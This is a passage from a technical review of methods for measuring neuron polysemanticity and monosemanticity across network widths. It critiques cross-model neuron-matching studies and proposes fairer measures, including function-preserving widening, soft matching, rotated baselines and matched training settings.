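Kurtosis can also miss monosemantic neurons in early layers, because it measures their direct effect on the predicted word. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the first two layers that fire on a single word, but neurons that clearly promote or suppress particular words become common only after about the middle of the network. The average kurtosis of matched neurons could therefore change if they are in different layers. Dravid and colleagues found matched neurons throughout the networks in no consistent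 pattern, and Pythia-6.9B had a concentration of them in its early layers. Gurnee and colleagues reduce the effect of layer differences by ranking each neuron against others in its own layer.

For image models, Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most, with maps of where the neuron responded. They used it to classify a neuron as monosemantic if a single visual feature explained all 20 images. At each model size, they tested five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched ones. As models grew, the fraction classified as monosemantic rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. This happened in OpenCLIP, in DINOv2 and in the image generators matched with DINOv2.

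GPT-5.4 labeled fewer neurons monosemantic when it was given more images, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same from 2 to 50 images.

An appendix reports a test of GPT-5.4's reliability. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, it had to pick which of ten new images would activate the neuron. Five were the images with the next-highest activations, and five came from the bottom half of the activation range. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. It found about 70 per cent of the activating images, and 87 per cent of the images it picked were correct. The test covered five groups of 100 random neurons.

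This shows that GPT-5.4 can often recognise what activates a neuron, but not that it judges monosemanticity correctly. As in the test that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people, a polysemantic neuron can be just as predictable as a monosemantic one. The GPT-5.4 test also used only OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest OpenCLIP model in the study, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 judges neurons in larger models equally well.

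Dravid and colleagues tested selectivity beyond the top 20 examples in a small experiment with program code. They chose a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B whose top examples were JavaScript, and used its average activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. This worked almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, whose top examples also suggested that it detected JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. The experiment covered only one neuron of each kind, but it shows that top examples can make a neuron look more selective than it is.

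### How an average misleads

The following example uses invented selectivity scores from 0 to 1. It assumes that the larger model has 50 times as many neurons and that the number of matched neurons grows as the total number raised to the power 0.6, so the matched share falls from 10 to 2.1 per cent.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Matched share | 10% | 2.1% |
| Average score, matched neurons | 0.50 | 0.80 |
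| Average score, unmatched neurons | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average score, all neurons | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Average selectivity drops from 0.23 in the small model to 0.19 in the large one, although the large model's matched neurons are much more selective and there are about ten times as many of them. If the matched share had stayed at 10 per cent, the large model would have averaged 0.24, slightly more than the small one. The decline therefore comes from the smaller share of matched neurons. The average correctly describes a neuron picked at random, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the most selective neurons had become less selective.

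Splitting neurons into matched and unmatched groups can also bias the comparison. If matching tends to pick the most selective neurons, the matched group's average selectivity rises as its share of the model shrinks. Suppose selectivity has the same normal distribution in both models, and matching always picks the top neurons. If 10 per cent of neurons match in the small model and 2.1 per cent in the large one, the matched neurons will look more selective in the large model, averaging 2.4 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.8.

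In that case, however, the unmatched neurons would also become slightly more selective, because they would include some that were selective enough to match in the small model. Dravid and colleagues found that the unmatched neurons became less selective in Pythia and in the image models. Exclusivity may explain some of the rise in selectivity among matched neurons, but not why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

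### A model that assumes superposition

Dravid and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. It ranks features by importance, with the importance of feature *r* proportional to *r* to the power −β, where β is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score *s*ᵣ, which compares the feature's signal in its best neuron with everything else in that neuron. The network chooses the scores to maximise

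Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where *w*ᵣ is the importance of feature *r*, *N* is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a noisy feature cleaner is worth more than making a clean feature even cleaner.

The best solution isolates features down to a cutoff rank *r*₀, with *s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)ᵝ − 1, and leaves the rest in superposition. Both the cutoff and the number of features clean enough to match between models grow as *N* to the power 1/β. With β = 2, four times as many neurons give about twice as many matched features, so the matched share of neurons halves. Features that were already well isolated become about four times cleaner. A growth exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

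The model also predicts that larger networks will have clean neurons for rarer features. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the text that most activated matched neurons did shift towards code and mathematics as network size increased. Random unmatched neurons showed no such shift.

But the model assumes that features outnumber neurons at every size, so it can't be evidence that large networks are still in superposition, or show what would happen if a layer became wide enough for every feature. The researchers also recovered the predicted exponents from simulated networks that followed the model, but this only shows that the matching procedure would detect such a pattern if it existed.

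The capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues starts from similar assumptions but gives a roughly constant share of dedicated dimensions until features run out. It allows each feature at most one dimension, whereas Dravid and colleagues set no limit on how clean a feature can become. Without such a limit, the most important feature takes about 60 per cent of the total isolation budget in a large network when β = 2. The shrinking share therefore depends on how the model limits capacity as well as on having more features than neurons.

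### What else may be in the unmatched group

Dravid and colleagues describe the unmatched neurons as a crowded, polysemantic background. This fits their selectivity measures, but a neuron can also fail to match for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity. The study doesn't distinguish between the following possibilities.

Dead neurons never activate, so they don't correlate with anything and can't match. They would probably also lower the unmatched group's average kurtosis, because a neuron that never fired in training would keep largely random output weights. This matters for OPT, where larger models generally have more dead neurons. But dead neurons alone could reduce the matched share from 10 to 2.1 per cent only if they made up 79 per cent of the large model's neurons, and Voita and colleagues found levels above 70 per cent only in some layers. Pythia and GPT-2 use the GELU activation function,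 which rarely outputs an exact zero, and matches between them also grew more slowly than the number of neurons.

Neurons that rarely fire may fire too few times in 10 million tokens to show a reliable correlation. Firing rarely doesn't always prevent a match, since Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons fired less often than others in their layers. When Dravid and colleagues increased the sample for Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B from 1,000 to 100 million tokens, the set of matches became more stable. However, they ran this check at only one model size, and neurons in larger models may fire less often.

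The nearest-neighbour rule can leave redundant neurons unmatched. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example for one-to-one matching, in which one network represents faces with six neurons and another with five. The sixth neuron has no counterpart, although it may be just as monosemantic as the others.

The nearest-neighbour rule can discard many more copies than that. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 seemingly duplicate neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Suppose two models each have 105 such neurons, which carry the same signal with different amounts of unrelated noise. Every neuron then correlates most strongly with the least noisy copy in the other model. Only the two least noisy copies match, and the other 104 in each model are counted as unmatched. If larger models have more copies, the matched share will fall even if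 every copy is monosemantic. The number of matches is then closer to the number of different features than to the number of monosemantic neurons.

Dravid and colleagues partly checked for this by loosening the rule, so that two neurons matched if each was among the other's *k* nearest neighbours. They compared Pythia with OPT, and OpenCLIP with image generators. The number of pairs rose, but the exponents stayed below 1 and changed little, which makes it less likely that small groups of copies explain the trend. However, a fixed *k* could still miss most of a group of 105, and counting pairs can exaggerate the number of neurons, since five copies in each model could form 25 pairs.

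Another option is semi-matching, which pairs each neuron with its most correlated partner even if other neurons share that partner. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) recommends this when two systems differ in size. Copies then keep their partners, but every other neuron also gets one, however weak the correlation. When Li and colleagues used semi-matching on the first layer of AlexNet-style networks, the best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. A count of matched neurons would therefore need a correlation cut-off and would depend on the value chosen.

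Even a perfect matching rule wouldn't isolate the effect of width here, because the models also differ in depth. In the image experiments, generators of different sizes also come from different families.

The amount of training could also matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked five models and found that universal neurons appear early in training and steadily become more common, especially in deeper layers. All the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so the 12-billion-parameter model had 75 times fewer tokens per parameter than the 160-million-parameter one. If neurons in larger models take longer to become universal, stopping training too soon could explain some of the decline in the matched share.

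## Measurements that allow a fair comparison

Researchers can check a measure of polysemanticity before using it to compare two networks. They measure one trained network, widen it artificially without changing its output, and measure it again. If the result changes even though the added neurons respond to nothing new, the measure could also differ between two networks of different widths whose neurons are equally polysemantic.

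### Widening a network without changing its function

In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) describe a way to widen a layer without changing the input to the next layer. They developed it to speed up the training of large networks. They give each new neuron the incoming weights of an existing one, then divide the outgoing weights equally among the original and its copies. If a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.8 gains one copy, each of the two gets 0.4, and the next layer receives the same total as before.

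Chen and colleagues pick the neurons to copy at random, so some gain several copies and others none. For testing a measurement, it's better to choose them deliberately. If 40 of a layer's 100 neurons are clean, 100 random copies could easily include 30 to 50 clean ones, so the share of clean neurons could change by chance alone. Chen and colleagues also add a little noise to the copies so that further training can make them differ, which the test doesn't need.

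The method doesn't cover dead neurons, but these are easy to add to a ReLU layer. A new neuron with incoming weights of zero and a negative bias never activates, so it can't affect the output.

The table takes the earlier example of a layer with 100 neurons, 40 of them clean, and widens it to 200 in three ways.

| Measure | Original | 100 dead neurons added | Every neuron copied | 40 clean neurons copied, 60 dead added |
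|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic share | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Monosemantic count | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Concept coverage | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of living neurons | 40% | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Share after removing dead neurons and copies | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the last column, the share of all neurons stays at 40 per cent only because the copies raise it as much as the dead neurons lower it. Removing the dead neurons but not the copies raises it to 57 per cent, so correcting for one confound can give a less accurate figure than correcting for none.

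Coverage and the share in the bottom row pass all three tests, but so would a measure that always gave the same value. A further test should check that the measure changes when it should. Suppose each of the 60 mixed neurons adds up the activations of two clean neurons in the previous layer, such as one for cats and one for cars, with positive weights and no bias. The sum is never negative, so the ReLU does not change it. A researcher can then replace each mixed neuron with two neurons, one that keeps only the cat input and one that keeps only the car input, and give both the mixed neuron's outgoing weights. The network's output stays the same, but the layer now has 160 neurons, all of them clean. A good measure should rise from 40 to 100 per cent.

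This second test also shows that an unchanged output doesn't guarantee unchanged polysemanticity. In the first three widenings, the polysemanticity figure should not change because the new neurons add no new kind of response.

The share after removing dead neurons and copies can still mislead in real networks. The removal may discard neurons that cleanly detect rare patterns and neurons that look alike but have different functions, while keeping neurons that are sums of others or don't affect the output. The share also depends on the concept list and activation threshold.

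### The best neuron for each concept

Researchers can avoid deciding which neurons to remove by averaging over concepts instead of neurons. For each concept on a list, they find the neuron that detects it best on half of the data and score that neuron on the other half. They then average the scores over the list. The number of concepts is the same at both widths, so adding dead neurons or copies of existing ones doesn't change the average.

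The second half of the data matters because a wider layer has more neurons that could match a concept by chance. Suppose none of the neurons is related to the concept, and the researcher computes correlations on 1,000 images. The best of 256 independent neurons will have a correlation of about 0.09 by chance, and the best of 2,048 about 0.11. On new images, both will average about zero. Network Dissection chooses each neuron's label and scores it on the same images, so it lacks this protection. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* compares networks more safely, by matching neurons on training data and computing their correlations on test data.

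The score also has to penalise false alarms, as the F1 score does. If cats and cars are equally common, a neuron that fires on every cat and every car but nothing else gets an F1 score of 0.67 for cats, compared with 1 for a neuron that fires on every cat and nothing else.

A wide layer can score lower on this measure because its neurons are more specific than the concepts on the list. If it has a separate neuron for each of ten equally common dog breeds and the list contains only "dog", the best detector finds a tenth of the dogs and gets an F1 score of 0.18. A narrow layer with one general dog neuron scores 1. Dravid and colleagues similarly note that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is mammals and polysemantic if the concepts are species. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the list before they look at either network, and by repeating the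 comparison with a broader and a narrower list.

The measure also ignores every neuron that isn't the best match for any concept, so a layer with one clean neuron per concept and thousands of mixed ones gets a perfect score. The measure may suit someone who wants to find a dog detector, but not someone who wants to explain what the whole layer does.

### Weighting neurons by their effect on the output

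A weighted share includes all the neurons but counts each in proportion to its effect on the network's output. It is the total effect of the monosemantic neurons divided by the total effect of all neurons. If all 100 neurons in the original layer have equal effects, the weighted share stays at 40 per cent in all three widenings. Dead neurons have no effect, and a neuron and its copy each have half the original neuron's effect, so researchers don't have to identify the copies or choose a cut-off for "living" neurons.

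Weighting neurons by the effect of removing them works only if the effects add up. Removing one of two copies changes the output half as much as removing the original neuron. If the researcher measures the squared change, each copy therefore gets a quarter of the original's weight, and the pair gets half. In the widening that copies only the clean neurons, their weighted share would drop from 40 to 25 per cent.

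Using the size of each neuron's contribution solves that problem but fails when two copies have large outgoing weights of opposite sign. The pair described earlier, with weights of 50.5 and −49.5, would count 100 times as much as the single neuron it replaced. Signed contributions would add up to the right total, but two useful neurons that push the output in opposite directions could cancel each other.

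Any average effect also gives little weight to rare features, so a clean neuron that matters on one input in a million hardly counts, even if it's essential on that input. Neurons that can stand in for one another, like the six for words after "an", look unimportant if the researcher removes them one at a time. It makes sense to report the weighted share next to the plain one, because a large gap between them would suggest that neurons with little effect largely determine the plain share.

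### Equal-sized samples

Sampling the same number of living neurons at random from each layer removes the wider layer's advantage of having more neurons to choose from. In the earlier illustration of a fixed concept list, 40 per cent of neurons at every width match one of 100 concepts. The layer of 256 neurons covered 64 concepts and the layer of 2,048 covered all 100. A random sample of 256 neurons from the wider layer would also cover about 64, correctly showing that its neurons are no more likely to match a concept.

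In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), the average monosemanticity score stayed similar as the autoencoders grew from 1 to 64 times the width of the layer they were applied to, but the number of units above any given score rose. Equal-sized samples of units would have shown a similar average at every width. These results are for autoencoder units, not a network's own neurons.

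Sampling doesn't remove the effect of copies. In the original layer of 100 neurons, a sample of 50 covers 20 concepts on average. After every neuron gains a copy, a sample of the same size covers 17.5, because it sometimes includes both members of a pair. If only the clean neurons gain copies, it covers 23.5, because a larger share of the living neurons is clean.

Sampling the same number of neurons from each network also doesn't isolate the effect of width if the networks differ in other ways. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 random neurons from each of several language models of different sizes. For each neuron, it compared the monosemanticity scores on the best-matching feature with the scores on all inputs, and found that the best feature stood out less in larger models. This comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of layer width.

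The pilot study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* can guide the choice of sample size. Samples of 60 of its 80 neurons gave averages with a standard deviation of only 0.006. This understates the variation to expect in a new study, because each sample contained three quarters of the reference set. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, the average for 60 neurons sampled from a layer of thousands would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. When the pilot study kept all 80 neurons but used only one image and one trial for each, the standard deviation was 0.038, and the average was slightly too low.

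### Soft matching between layers of different size

The mutual nearest-neighbour rule leaves most copies without a partner. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose a rule that lets neurons share partners without favouring the wider layer. Each layer gets a total weight of 1, divided equally among its neurons, so a neuron has a weight of 1/100 in a layer of 100 and 1/200 in a layer of 200. The method pairs all the weight in one layer with all the weight in the other, splitting a neuron's weight between partners where necessary, to get the highest possible score:

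*s* = max Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron *i* in one layer and neuron *j* in the other, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair. When the layers have the same number of neurons, the measure becomes the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

Khosla and Williams show the advantage of soft matching with three layers. Two have three neurons each and nothing in common, while the third has six neurons, one matching each neuron in the other two. Pairing every neuron in a small layer with its best match in the large one gives both small layers a perfect score, which wrongly suggests that they also match each other. Soft matching gives each small layer a score of 0.5 against the large one.

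Under this formula, copying every neuron doesn't change the score, because the two copies of a neuron have the same total weight as the original. Dead neurons do change it, because they take up weight and correlate with nothing. Their correlation is undefined, so the researcher has to set it to zero or leave them out. The next table applies the measures described so far to the three widenings, assuming the original neurons all have equal effects and are uncorrelated with each other.

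| Measure | Original | Dead neurons added | Every neuron copied | Clean neurons copied, dead added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a clean best detector | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share weighted by effect | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Concepts covered by 50 living neurons | 20 | 20 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Soft matching with the original layer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |

Removing the dead neurons before matching raises the two low soft-matching scores to 1 and 0.83. The second score stays below 1 because only the clean neurons, not the mixed ones, have copies.

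As with nearest-neighbour matches, a high soft-matching score doesn't mean that the neurons are monosemantic. Soft matching is more useful for deciding which neurons to compare. If a neuron in the narrow layer responds to both cats and cars, and the wide layer has a separate neuron for each, the method can divide the first neuron's weight between the other two. The researcher can then check whether those two are less polysemantic. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that split matches arise naturally whenever the layers differ in width, so a split alone isn't evidence that they are. The paper also extends the method to match whole layers, which would help when two networks have different depths.

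### Baselines of the same width

None of these measures fully corrects for the concept list, the cut-off for a match, or the larger number of candidate neurons in a wide layer. Researchers can estimate those effects by measuring a layer of the same width that has not learned any clean neurons.

The simplest baseline is an untrained network. Suppose a narrow layer matches 60 concepts after training and 10 before, while a wide layer matches 95 after and 40 before. Training then accounts for about 50 concepts in the narrow layer and 55 in the wide one, so most of the wide layer's apparent advantage of 35 concepts comes from having more neurons. The subtraction is rough, because trained neurons may match some of the same concepts as untrained ones, and the two can have very different activation patterns.

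A randomly rotated layer is a closer comparison, since it contains everything the trained layer has learned. Zhou and colleagues used this baseline for Network Dissection. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing each neuron with a random mixture of the 256. Reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights gives a network with the same output. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original, and partial rotations gave numbers in between.

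Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated layer. They froze the lower layers, then reinitialised and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it, so the layer remained almost as useful despite the loss of detectors. Khosla and Williams found a similar dependence on the individual neurons when they compared separately trained image classifiers. Rotating one network's layer steadily reduced its soft-matching score with the other, even when the two networks had different architectures.

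To compare widths, researchers would rotate both layers and measure the drop in the number of concepts each detects. Each rotated layer has the same width, data, concept list and cut-off as the original. If the wide layer detects more concepts only because it offers more directions to search, its rotated version should have about the same advantage over the rotated narrow layer.

Surplus neurons can also distort this baseline. If 100 of a layer's 200 neurons are dead, a rotation spreads the activity of the other 100 over all 200 directions, so the baseline has twice as many active directions as the real layer has active neurons. Copies have a similar effect. If 100 of the neurons are exact copies of the other 100, the real layer has 100 different neurons while the rotated one has 200 different mixtures. Researchers should therefore remove dead neurons and exact copies before rotating. Rotation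 also removes sparse firing, which strongly affects explanation scores, because a mixture of hundreds of neurons is almost never inactive.

### A polysemanticity index with its own null

The index of Gupta and Kumar builds a baseline into the score of each neuron. After sorting the 50 patches that activate a neuron most strongly into clusters, they compute three numbers:

- ***S*, separation:** how much closer each patch is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, according to CLIP.
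- ***Q*, agreement with labels:** how well the clusters line up with the classes of the images that the patches came from.
- ***D*, distinctness:** how much better the best-matching phrase fits each cluster than the second-best phrase does, averaged over clusters.

They then compute each of the three numbers on 20 randomised versions of the data and convert the real value to a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three scores. A neuron at chance on all three gets 0.125, and one that looks clearly polysemantic on all three gets close to 1.

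Gupta and Kumar tested the index on two stages of a single pretrained ResNet-50, so there is no evidence about how it behaves across widths. They found higher values in the later stage and attributed this to depth. But the later stage has twice as many channels (2,048 instead of 1,024), so this comparison changes width and depth together.

Gupta and Kumar's null for *S* doesn't work as described. It randomly rotates the patches' positions in CLIP's space, but *S* depends only on distances, which, as they note, rotation preserves. Every rotated version should therefore have the same value as the original, apart from small differences caused by how the clustering algorithm starts, and all neurons should score about 0.5 on this part. But they report that *S* separates real neurons from the null perfectly in the later stage, so either the code does something else or the calibration is wrong.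 A better null would draw 50 points from a single cloud with the same overall spread and cluster those.

Another limitation of *D* is that it compares phrases within each cluster but not the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would count as distinct. The list also contains every concept in six sentence templates, so a cluster's two best phrases could both be "dog" in different wording, which would make the gap between them small even for a perfectly clear cluster.

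The rankings aren't very stable either. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a neuron ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42. Replacing CLIP's text encoder changed *D* even more, with a correlation of 0.21.

Per-neuron calibration is still a good idea for width comparisons, because it can remove structure that appears in a neuron's top patches by chance. It wouldn't remove the effect of dead or duplicate neurons on a layer's average, since each neuron still counts once.

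### Training the networks comparably

Even a perfect measurement can't separate the effect of width from the effect of a difference in training. The networks should differ only in their number of neurons and have the same depth, data, loss function, activation function and normalisation. Normalisation is easy to overlook, but Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet substantially reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate the representations in its layers during training.

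The learning rate is harder to control. *LpWM* (2026) trains environment models with internal representations of 384 to 4,096 numbers. It warns that using one learning rate for all layers at every width can confuse the effect of width with the effect of optimisation. Researchers can tune the learning rate separately for each width, or tune it once and adjust it for other widths with a formula. The best-known formula is maximal update parametrisation (μP), which aims to make a layer's activations change at the same rate during training whatever its width.

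*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) adjusts the training settings for a network *m* times as wide as the one used for tuning. For the hidden weights, it divides the learning rate by *m*, multiplies the weight decay by *m*, and divides the scale of the initial values by √*m*. It also divides the input to the final layer by *m*. In the paper's experiments, settings adjusted this way carried over well to other widths at the same depth but not to a much deeper network.

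The change in weight decay is important. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explain why by looking at the size of each update relative to the existing weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and respond weakly to any particular input, especially in a wide layer. An update points in the direction of the inputs, so the same relative change has a larger effect in a wider layer, and μP shrinks the updates to compensate. But when they trained language models, this difference disappeared early, and for most of the run equal relative updates had about equal effects at both widths.

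With standard weight decay, the relative updates eventually settle at a size proportional to √(learning rate × weight decay). If a researcher makes a network four times as wide, divides the learning rate by four and leaves the weight decay alone, its relative updates settle at half the size of the narrow network's. Its features could be less developed after the same number of steps, which might look like an effect of width on polysemanticity. Multiplying the weight decay by four keeps the product constant and avoids this.

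Other work suggests that researchers should still check the learning rate at each width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the best rate kept rising with width for some newer optimisers, even under μP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that learning rates transferred almost as well under ordinary training as under μP once the embedding layer had a much higher rate. The μP formula may therefore matter less than making each layer learn at a suitable speed.

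Choosing the learning rate that gives the lowest loss may not be enough for a fair comparison, since toy networks with almost the same loss had very different neurons. A result is more convincing if it holds over a range of learning rates at both widths.

*Spectral Reach* (2026) studies how networks improve with scale, but its experimental design is a useful model here. It repeated a width experiment under μP to separate width from how strongly networks learn new features. The vision transformers all had four layers, and their feed-forward layers ranged from 384 to 1,536 neurons. A result that appears under both ordinary training and μP is less likely to come from the way the learning rate scales.

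### Do networks learn the same features at different widths?

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and language models of different widths under μP. Once the networks were wide enough, they had nearly the same loss throughout training and made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5M, a simple image task, 128 channels per layer were enough. Networks trained on ImageNet needed about 512, and a language model trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000.

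The networks' internal representations also became more alike. Vyas and colleagues compared how similarly each layer represented different inputs, and found good agreement across large widths. But this comparison can't detect polysemanticity, because rotating a layer's activations changes what its neurons respond to without changing how similar the representations of any two inputs are. They also plotted the distribution of the neurons' values before the nonlinearity, which looked almost the same at every width. That distribution depends on individual neurons, but it doesn't show which inputs produced the values, so a neuron that responds only to cats and one that responds to both cats and cars could contribute the same values.

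The theory behind these experiments treats the neurons in a very wide layer as independent draws from one distribution, which is the same at every width. If that is right, the expected monosemantic share should stay constant, the count should grow in proportion to width, and coverage should level off once the layer contains every type of neuron. Any change in the share would then have to come from a difference in training or from layers too narrow for the theory to apply. Vyas and colleagues didn't measure the share, the count or coverage, and they found that the agreement between widths weakened on harder tasks, later in training and when training repeated the same data.

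In their experiments, the variation in a network's output between initialisations was inversely proportional to its width. If the monosemantic share behaves the same way, which the experiments did not test, a layer of 256 neurons needs four times as many training runs as one of 1,024 for an equally precise average. Researchers should also treat each run as one observation when they test for a difference between widths. Abedsoltan and colleagues combine the specialised neurons from three runs in one histogram, which is a reasonable way to display them, but a test on those runs would have only three independent results, even with thousands of neurons.

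Networks of different width may also reach the same loss at different times. Comparing them after the same number of training examples can favour the network that learns faster, while comparing them at the same loss can involve one that has had much less training. Neither comparison is correct in general, so researchers should save several checkpoints of each network and make both. The problem is smallest where Vyas and colleagues found overlapping loss curves, because networks with the same amount of training then also have the same loss. Training should continue well after the loss levels off, because the number of clean neurons can still be rising.

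A researcher could also train a narrow network, make a widened copy using Net2Net, and continue training both for the same number of steps. The two would start from the same features, so later differences would be easier to attribute to the extra neurons. Chen and colleagues found that image classifiers widened this way reached the same final accuracy as wide networks trained from scratch, and reached it sooner. They didn't examine whether the widened networks had similar neurons to those trained from scratch, and a widened network might keep more of the narrow network's features than one trained from scratch would learn.

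### What would support a claim about superposition

A fair comparison of neurons can show that wider layers are less polysemantic, but a claim about superposition requires counting the features that researchers can recover from each layer. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of features with overlapping directions that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would support a claim of superposition.

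The packing degree depends on the decoder. In the earlier example of two features stored in one number, if each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, a ReLU decoder explains about 99 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains only half. If the required accuracy is 90 per cent, the packing degree is 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with the linear one. A fair comparison needs the same type of decoder, required accuracy and distribution of features at both widths.

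Suppose a narrow layer of 100 neurons has 150 recoverable features and a wide layer of 200 neurons has 240 features. Both layers are in superposition, and the wide one stores more features. But the packing degree falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the wide layer has less superposition per dimension.

The packing degree fails the widening test if "dimensions" means neurons. Copying every neuron in the narrow layer would lower its packing degree from 1.5 to 0.75, and the superposition would seem to disappear. Dividing by the number of independent directions in the activations avoids this, because copied neurons add no independent directions.

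In trained networks, the main difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of features. Testing for known concepts gives at best a lower limit on the number of features a layer represents. Broden's 1,197 concepts are too few to demonstrate superposition in a layer with 2,048 independent directions, even if a decoder recovered them all. With a longer list, researchers could demonstrate superposition, but it would be harder to establish that a wider layer has less of it, because that layer may represent features that aren't on the list.

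The list also has to exclude concepts that are combinations of others. If one neuron responds only to cats and another only to dogs, a flexible decoder can also recover "cat or dog" and "cat but no dog" from them, which gives four properties from two dimensions without any superposition. Shi and colleagues also distinguish recovering a feature from showing that the network uses it, which requires changing the feature and observing the effect on the output.

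### What a study should report

- The width, depth and parameter count of each network, and every training setting that differs between them.
- The monosemantic share, monosemantic count and concept coverage, with the number of dead neurons and copies and the rules for identifying them.
- How each figure changes when the narrow network is widened without changing its function.
- The concept list, activation threshold and amount of data.
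- The same figures for untrained and rotated layers at each width.
- Results for each seed and for several learning rates, at equal loss and after equal training.
- For a claim about superposition, the number of recoverable features and independent directions, the decoder, the required accuracy and the distribution of features.
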